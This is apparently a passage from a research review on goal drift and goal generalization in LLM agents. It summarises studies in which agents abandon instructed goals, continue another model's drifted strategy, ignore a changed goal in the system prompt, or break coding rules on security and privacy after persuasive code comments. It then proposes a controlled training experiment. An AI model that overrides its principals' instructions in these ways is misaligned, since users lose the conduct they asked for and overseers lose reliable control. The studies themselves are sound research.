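The four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when given a simple statement of the profit goal, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when given the emissions goal. Drift fell substantially when the prompt described the goal as the agent's only one and told it to ignore the other. Part of the measured drift may therefore have been a reasonable interpretation of a vague instruction, since a fund manager who gets complaints from stakeholders might well reconsider a policy.

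In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue one goal temporarily and then return to its main goal. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never made new investments that counted as drift, though it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of only 16 steps. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines goal drift as a temporary subgoal coming to dominate the overall goal. For example, a household agent might keep washing cups and never take one to the desk.

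When Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length, most drift scores fell sharply, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of strings. They take this as suggestive evidence that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, an agent that copies random strings can't buy or sell anything, so a high score in this test doesn't mean it has adopted another goal.

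Some models may drift less because they are better at reminding themselves of the main goal during the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a temporary phase that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had carried out, and Claude drifted more when it continued from GPT-4o mini's. However, most of these differences were not statistically significant, and a large gap in drift between the two models remained in both cases.

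Newer models are much less affected by the emails and articles. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the investment test with a stronger prompt. Except for GPT-4o mini, every model tested, including GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed essentially no drift over 30 steps.

The result changed when the models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued its mistaken strategy. Models that reasoned before acting generally resisted this strategy more, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the goal consistently. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect with running totals, where earlier errors in the history made later ones more likely.

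Some models knew the goal but did not fully carry it out. After a long temporary phase run by GPT-4o mini, most of them put new money into profitable companies, as the instructions now required, but kept the old low-emission investments. Menon and colleagues count this as drift. It could also be a failure to use an ability the models have, because they had sold such investments in other tests.

In another test, the researchers let a model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to low emissions. This resembles a goal-swap test, except that the history came from pursuing the old goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the new goal, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. An agent can therefore follow its initial goal well and still fail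 to respond when the goal in its input changes.

### Values that compete with an instruction

Drift towards another goal is easier to recognise if it happens in only one direction. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on a series of 12 programming requests, with a rule to follow throughout. One version of the rule required the agent to skip a repeated identity check, favouring speed over security, while another required the check. The code contained comments arguing against whichever rule applied.

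GPT-5 mini began by following the rule to skip the security check, but in every run it had broken the rule by the ninth request. It seldom broke the rule that required the check. Inability is an unlikely explanation, because the agent had followed the same rule earlier and skipping the check takes less work. Saebo and colleagues conclude that the agent valued security more than speed, and they found similar asymmetries for privacy and password handling.

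The three models behaved differently. Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke a rule unless comments contained arguments against that rule. Grok Code Fast 1 protected privacy less over time, and its messages to the user described exporting records without anonymising them.

Some of these violations were not clearly failures. Some comments were written as notices from a security reviewer or reports of a legal order, and a careful employee might obey such a notice until someone clarified the instructions. But anyone able to edit the code could write a false notice. The study ran each combination of model and rule only ten times, and because all the conflicts involved safety in some way, it can't establish how agents treat ordinary preferences such as readable code.

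### What frontier agents add

The most capable agents of 2026 provide only observational evidence about what is possible. We can see whether a finished system succeeds, but we can't compare it with an otherwise identical system that skipped one part of the training.

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of 135 unfamiliar games that gives the agent no instructions or stated goal. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that people solved every game, while the best frontier model scored 0.37% at the benchmark's launch. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra with its Standard harness, the program that connects a model to its environment and controls what information the model keeps between actions.

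The same model scored 99.9% with another harness, the Provider Adapter. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning state, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the higher score to the harness and adds that ARC Prize revised five metrics after the launch.

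The harness clearly made a large difference, but the result also depended on the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% when the official harness discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported 38.3% with a set-up that kept the reasoning and summarised older material. A model can therefore score low because the harness prevents it from using its ability, even if it is pursuing the goal.

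The scoring makes the gap harder to interpret. For each level, the benchmark divides the number of actions a skilled human needed by the number the agent needed, squares the result and caps it at 1. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as the human scores only 1% on that level. An agent that solved every level with 26% more actions than the human would score about 63%, so Astra's 62.7% does not mean that it failed more than a third of the levels.

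These results are strong evidence that a current agent can work out an unstated goal in an unfamiliar game and achieve it. They are much weaker evidence that it follows instructions. An agent that always pursues whatever completes the level could score 100% and still complete the level when a user asks it not to. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the system impressive but points out that we don't know how robust its ability is.

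### Why the training history matters

Even perfect performance on stated, unseen goals would not show that supervised goal labels had caused it. Brown and Young describe how developers typically train frontier models in several stages: pretraining on text, supervised fine-tuning, RL from human feedback, and RL on tasks with checkable answers. Some add training meant to shape the model's character. Any of these stages could teach a model to pursue a described outcome, and later stages could strengthen or weaken what earlier ones taught.

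Suppose an instruction-tuned agent is told to put a clean cup in the safe and does so, although no supervised example contains that goal. The agent may have been rewarded for similar tasks thousands of times during RL, or it may have encountered the goal in pretraining. Outsiders can't check either possibility if the developer keeps the training data private.

Failures are equally hard to trace. When an agent does something its user did not authorise, it may have copied the habit from supervised examples, or RL may have rewarded results it got by ignoring a limit. A vague instruction could also produce the same behaviour without any fault in training. Saebo and colleagues suggest that Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy because it had weaker safety training than the other models, but they could not vary that training to test this.

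If the training data were fully disclosed, researchers could search it for a test goal, but they still wouldn't know how the agent would have behaved without the goal labels. To find out, they would have to train two versions of the same model and change only the labels.

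## An experiment that would separate the explanations

To find out what goal labels teach a model, researchers would have to train models that differ only in their labels, then test them on goals that are certainly new. The design below is a proposal. Of the studies above, Carta and colleagues' comparison of RL with cloning comes closest, but all of their agents had correct goals, so the results can't show what the goals contributed.

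### A world with invented words and rules

The world is a text game like the household, with invented words for the 10 actions, 20 objects and 10 places that make up its goals. A typical goal is "put a blicked mib in the tolp". Basic commands such as "take", "crack" and "wrap" stay in English, because unfamiliar command names would test something else. A page of rules in the prompt supplies the rest:

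- A mib has a shell, and nothing affects it until somebody cracks it.
- To blick an object, press it against the cold stone and then wet it.
- The tolp dries whatever goes into it, so wrap wet objects first.

After finding a mib, the agent has to crack it, press it against the stone, wet it, wrap it and put it in the tolp. The object, the action and the place each add steps. A new combination can therefore require a sequence of commands that no training attempt contains, which never happens when researchers only rename things.

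A program should generate the words and rules at random, after the model's developers have finished collecting pretraining data. Pretraining may still help the model read the rules, but the model can't have learned from it that mibs have shells.

The world has 10 × 20 × 10 = 2,000 goals. The models train on 1,600 of them and face the other 400 only in the test. Three more tests cover harder kinds of novelty:

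- **Longer sequences.** Some training attempts join two goals with "then", and the test joins five.
- **A new kind of outcome.** Every training goal puts something somewhere, while the test asks the agent to leave nothing in the tolp.
- **Changed rules.** The test comes with a new page of rules, on which blicking might mean wetting an object before pressing it. Training must include several versions of the page, since a model can learn to ignore text that never changes.

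### Checking that only the combination is new

If a model had never encountered a tolp, its failure to put a blicked mib in one would be no evidence about recombination. *Measuring Compositional Generalization* (2019) gives a general rule for dividing data in such tests. It calls the parts atoms and their combinations compounds. Atoms should be about equally common in training and test, while compounds should differ as much as possible. If $p_k$ is the share of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in the test, the two measures of difference are

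$$D_A=1-\sum_k\sqrt{p_k\,q_k},\qquad D_C=1-\sum_k p_k^{0.1}\,q_k^{0.9}$$

for atoms and compounds respectively. Both are 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when nothing overlaps. The recommended limit for $D_A$ is 0.02. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) also required $D_C$ to exceed 0.6.

In the proposed split, half of the 400 test goals come from 20 pairings of action and object that never occur in training, each with all 10 places. The other half come from 100 pairings that occur in training with eight of the 10 places, and the test uses the remaining two. If researchers spread the test goals evenly, every action and every place appears in 160 training goals and every object in 80. Each action and place then has a 10% share of both training and test goals, each object has a 5% share of both, and $D_A$ is exactly 0.

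$D_C$ is 1 for both halves if compounds are whole goals, but if they are pairings of action and object, it is 1 for the first half and only 0.07 for the second. A model that has learned to put blicked mibs in eight other places should be able to put them in the tolp fairly easily, so researchers should report the two halves separately.

Counting words in the goals isn't enough, because the training attempts matter too. A fuller check has four steps:

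1. Count the training goals that contain each action, object and place, and each pairing of them.
2. Have a scripted player solve every withheld goal. For each command it uses, find training attempts that needed the same command for the same reason, such as cracking a mib.
3. Replay every training attempt and look for any moment at which a withheld goal was true.
4. Replace the attempts that fail step 3, then repeat the counts.

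Step 3 is needed because Ghugare and colleagues found supposedly unseen pairs in a standard dataset. It also applies to RL practice, since an exploring agent might drop a blicked mib into the tolp by accident. Researchers should exclude such attempts from training and report how many there were.

Seeing a part once in training may not be enough for a model to use it in new combinations. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) swaps examples between training and test until every atom, or basic part, appears at least once in training. But in *COGS* (2020), a test of sentence interpretation, models were significantly better at using a word in new roles after 100 training examples of it than after one.

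### Six ways to train and three places to start

| Group | Source of the attempts | Goal in the training prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Correct goals | Scripted player that always succeeds | The goal the player pursued |
| No goals | The same attempts | None |
| Shuffled goals | The same attempts | The goal of some other attempt |
| Hindsight goals | Scripted player with too little time | What the attempt achieved |
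| Copy of RL | Successful attempts from an RL run | The goal the RL agent pursued |
| RL | The model's own attempts, with rewards | The goal the model is pursuing |

Every model receives the real goal at test time. The first three groups differ only in their goal labels during training. If training without goals works as well as training with correct ones, the model didn't need to learn anything from the labels. Shuffled goals look normal but don't help predict the next command, so training on them should teach the model to ignore its goal, which training without goals would not do.

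Hindsight labelling requires failed attempts, because the outcome of a successful attempt already matches the assigned goal. The scripted player could produce failures by delivering whatever object it has found when time runs out. These attempts differ from those of the first three groups, so an additional model should be trained on them, keeping the assigned goals.

Each method starts from random, pretrained and instruction-tuned weights of the same architecture, which makes 18 combinations. Published instruction-tuned models have often had RL too, so the researchers should do the instruction tuning themselves with supervised data only. A model trained with RL from random weights would probably never earn a reward, so all RL runs should begin with the same short period of imitation. The researchers should also test each starting model without fine-tuning, with the rules and some worked examples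 in its prompt.

If a model did better starting from pretrained weights than from random ones, that wouldn't show that pretraining had supplied relevant knowledge. Orhan (2021), in *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, tested models on two English-based tests of recombination. Models pretrained only on other languages, or only on code, did significantly better than models trained from scratch, while pretraining on protein sequences mostly made results worse. A model's failure when trained from random weights would also be weak evidence, because Orhan found that larger models were harder to train from scratch on such small datasets.

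### Why data, computation and interaction can't all match

Suppose an RL run makes 80,000 attempts, learns once from each and succeeds in half of them. By the estimate that Chu and colleagues used, generating a token takes a third as much computation as training on it. RL therefore spends 8 units on each token, while supervised training spends 6. The supervised copy could match the RL run in any of three ways:

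| What is equal | Successful attempts for the copy | Computation relative to RL | Attempts in the world relative to RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 80,000 | 0.75 | 2 |
| Computation | About 107,000 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Interaction | 40,000 | 0.375 | 1 |

The last column counts all the attempts needed to collect that many successes. The computation column leaves out the cost of producing them.

Repeating the 40,000 successes 2.7 times would equalise computation as well as interaction. However, the copy would train on more attempts in total than the RL agent, but fewer distinct ones. Hou and colleagues found that how far supervised training fell behind RL depended on what they matched, so a study should report all three comparisons.

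### Success, the gap and the goal swap

The success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the goal, averaged over goals. The gap is the success rate on seen goals minus the rate on unseen ones. Seen goals need new starting arrangements in the test, or the model could succeed by repeating a sequence of actions from training.

The unseen goals may happen to be harder than the seen ones. To rule this out, researchers can train a second model and withhold a different set of 400 goals. Each goal in the two sets is then unseen for one model and seen for the other, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

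Neither measure proves that a model uses its goal. In the five-state example, a policy that ignored its goal passed a test of an unseen one. The goal-swap test checks this directly:

1. Choose a situation in which two goals require different next commands. For instance, the agent stands in front of a mib and another object, with its hands empty.
2. Give the model the same history twice, first with one goal and then with the other.
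3. Score the pair as correct only if both commands are right.

If $A^*(h,g)$ is the set of commands that make progress towards goal $g$ after history $h$, the score over $n$ situations is

$$W=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[a_i\in A^*(h_i,g_i)\big]\;\mathbf{1}\big[a'_i\in A^*(h_i,g'_i)\big]$$

where $a_i$ is the command the model gives for goal $g_i$ and $a'_i$ the command it gives for goal $g'_i$. The two sets of correct commands must not overlap. A model that ignores its goal and always gives its most probable command then scores 0. If it samples its commands at random, it can score at most 25%, by splitting its probability evenly between the two correct sets.

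Changing one word of the goal at a time shows which part the model fails to use. An agent might respond correctly to a different object but not to a different place. As a control, researchers can reword the goal without changing its meaning, which should leave the agent's command unchanged.

### What each explanation predicts

| Test | Resemblance to training data | Ability already present before fine-tuning | Procedure learned from goals and trajectories |
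|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld combinations | Small gap if only the place is new to the pairing, large gap if the pairing itself is new | Small gap, from pretrained weights | Small gap |
| Longer sequences, new outcome, changed rules | Little success | About as good as the starting model with a careful prompt | Clearly better than the starting model |
| Random starting weights | Success on seen goals and close neighbours | Little success on unseen goals | Success on unseen goals, given enough data |
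| Training without goals | Much worse than with correct goals | Almost as good as with correct goals | Much worse than with correct goals |
| Goal swap with unseen goals | Fails unless similar goals had the same next command | Passes, even after training without goals | Passes only after training with informative goals |
| 1,600 training goals, or 400 with four times the attempts each | Variety helps on test goals close to the added ones | Little difference | Variety helps, even with new outcomes |

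Training without goals is the best test of whether the model already had the ability. The longer sequences and new outcomes are better for distinguishing a learned procedure from resemblance to the training data. It is quite possible that only pretrained models trained with correct goals will succeed on the harder tests, which would suggest that goal labels teach a procedure that depends on abilities from pretraining.

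The RL groups separately test where RL's advantage over the scripted recordings comes from. If the supervised copy matches the RL agent on unseen goals when both have the same amount of data, the advantage would come from the attempts RL produces. If the RL agent stays ahead, learning from failures or from fresh attempts probably matters as well.

### How many goals the test needs

Suppose one model achieves 60% of unseen goals and another 70%. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one where none exists. If each model attempts its own set of goals, the number needed per group is

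$$n=\frac{\Big(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two success rates and $\bar p$ is their average, 0.65. The constants for these error rates are $z_{\alpha/2}=1.96$ and $z_\beta=0.84$. The result is $(1.322+0.565)^2/0.01$, or about 356 independent goals per group, so the 400 withheld goals are just enough. Each half of 200 would reliably reveal only differences of about 13 points or more.

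Repeated attempts at one goal don't count as new goals. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show why by splitting the variance of an average success rate into two parts. With $M$ goals and $N$ attempts at each, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar p)=\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{\mathbb{E}[\rho(1-\rho)]}{N}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the chance of success on a particular goal and $\tau^2$ is how much that chance varies between goals. More attempts shrink the second term but leave $\tau^2$ as it is.

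Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses an example in which the goals' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so that $\tau^2$ is 1/12 and the average of $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 1/6. One attempt at each of 400 goals then gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. Ten attempts at each of 40 goals give 5 points, and even unlimited attempts at those 40 would give 4.6. Someone who treated the ten attempts as ten different goals would report about 2.5 points, half the correct figure.

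How much we learn from repeating a goal varies between real agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) measured the share of variance that came from differences between tasks. On GAIA, whose questions require tools and several steps, this share ranged from 30% to 77%. At those two extremes, ten attempts at one goal give only as much information as about 2.7 and 1.3 attempts at different goals, respectively.

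Rewordings of a goal cause the same problem. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit when it calculates uncertainty. It also cites a finding that standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

Even different goals aren't fully independent if they share a part. A model that never learns to blick will fail all 40 withheld goals that involve blicking. Miller recommends standard errors that allow for such clusters, and on one reading test they were three times as large as ordinary standard errors. The figure of 356 is therefore a minimum. A good remedy would be to generate five worlds with different words and rules, and train every combination of method and starting weights in each.

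### What pairing changes

Two models can attempt the same goals from the same starting arrangements. Only the goals that one model achieves and the other doesn't then help to tell them apart. McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend, compares how many of these each model achieved. If $d$ is the share of goals that exactly one model achieves and $\delta$ is the difference in success rates, Miller's sample-size formula becomes

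$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

For success rates of 60% and 70%, $d$ is 46% if the models' successes are unrelated. The formula then gives about 353 goals, almost the same number as before, but both models attempt the same goals. If the models mostly succeed on the same goals and $d$ is only 20%, about 150 goals are enough.

Pairing can't make up for too few training runs. To compare training methods, not just particular models, researchers should calculate one difference per world and treat the five differences as the data. A 95% confidence interval then extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the average difference, instead of 1.96. If the differences had a standard deviation of 6 points, that would be about 7 points either side.

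The 18 combinations also allow 153 pairwise comparisons, some of which would look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed published scores for nine language models on a 14,042-question test. After adjustment for all 36 possible comparisons, three of the eight gaps between models next to each other in the ranking were not significant. Researchers should choose a few comparisons in advance, such as correct goals against no goals when starting from pretrained weights, and adjust for those.

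### Would the results apply to ordinary language?

Success in the invented world would show that a training method can produce an agent that handles new goals, but it might not show which method works best on ordinary goals. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ranked six kinds of model on 18 tests of recombination and measured how well the rankings agreed, with 1 meaning the same order. Agreement averaged 0.54 between two human-written tests, but only 0.19 between a human-written test and an artificial one. It averaged 0.76 between different training runs on the same test, so unstable training can't explain most of the disagreement. These models were small and didn't act in an environment, but the result is a good reason not to rely on an invented world alone.

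Failure in an invented world is harder to interpret because, as Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025) point out in *SynthWorlds*, the reasoning may be too hard or the model may lack background knowledge it normally uses. They built two sets of linked documents with the same structure, one about real people and places and the other with invented names. When agents had to reach a target page by following links, and saw only the link names, they succeeded about 20 to 30 percentage points more often with real names. Letting them read the pages narrowed the gap by 9.3 points for GPT-5-mini and 7.0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the household game, the name "cup" similarly suggests looking in a cabinet, while "mib" gives no hint.

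The proposed experiment should therefore include three more versions of its world:

- Ordinary words with ordinary rules, where a sink cleans a cup.
- Ordinary words with invented rules, where a fridge cleans a cup.
- Invented words with ordinary rules, which is the household game with everything renamed.

Success rates will probably differ between the four versions, but the effects of training may not. If training with correct goals beats training with no goals by a similar amount in all four, the invented words and rules are unlikely to be responsible for the advantage. If the advantage disappears with ordinary words, the model may already have learned from pretraining what it learns from the labels in the invented world.

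None of these versions tests whether an agent meets expectations that people leave unsaid. The rules page covers everything that matters for a blicked mib, but someone who asks for a clean cup on the desk also expects the agent not to throw away the papers already there. An agent could pass every test in the design and still throw away the papers to make room for the cup.
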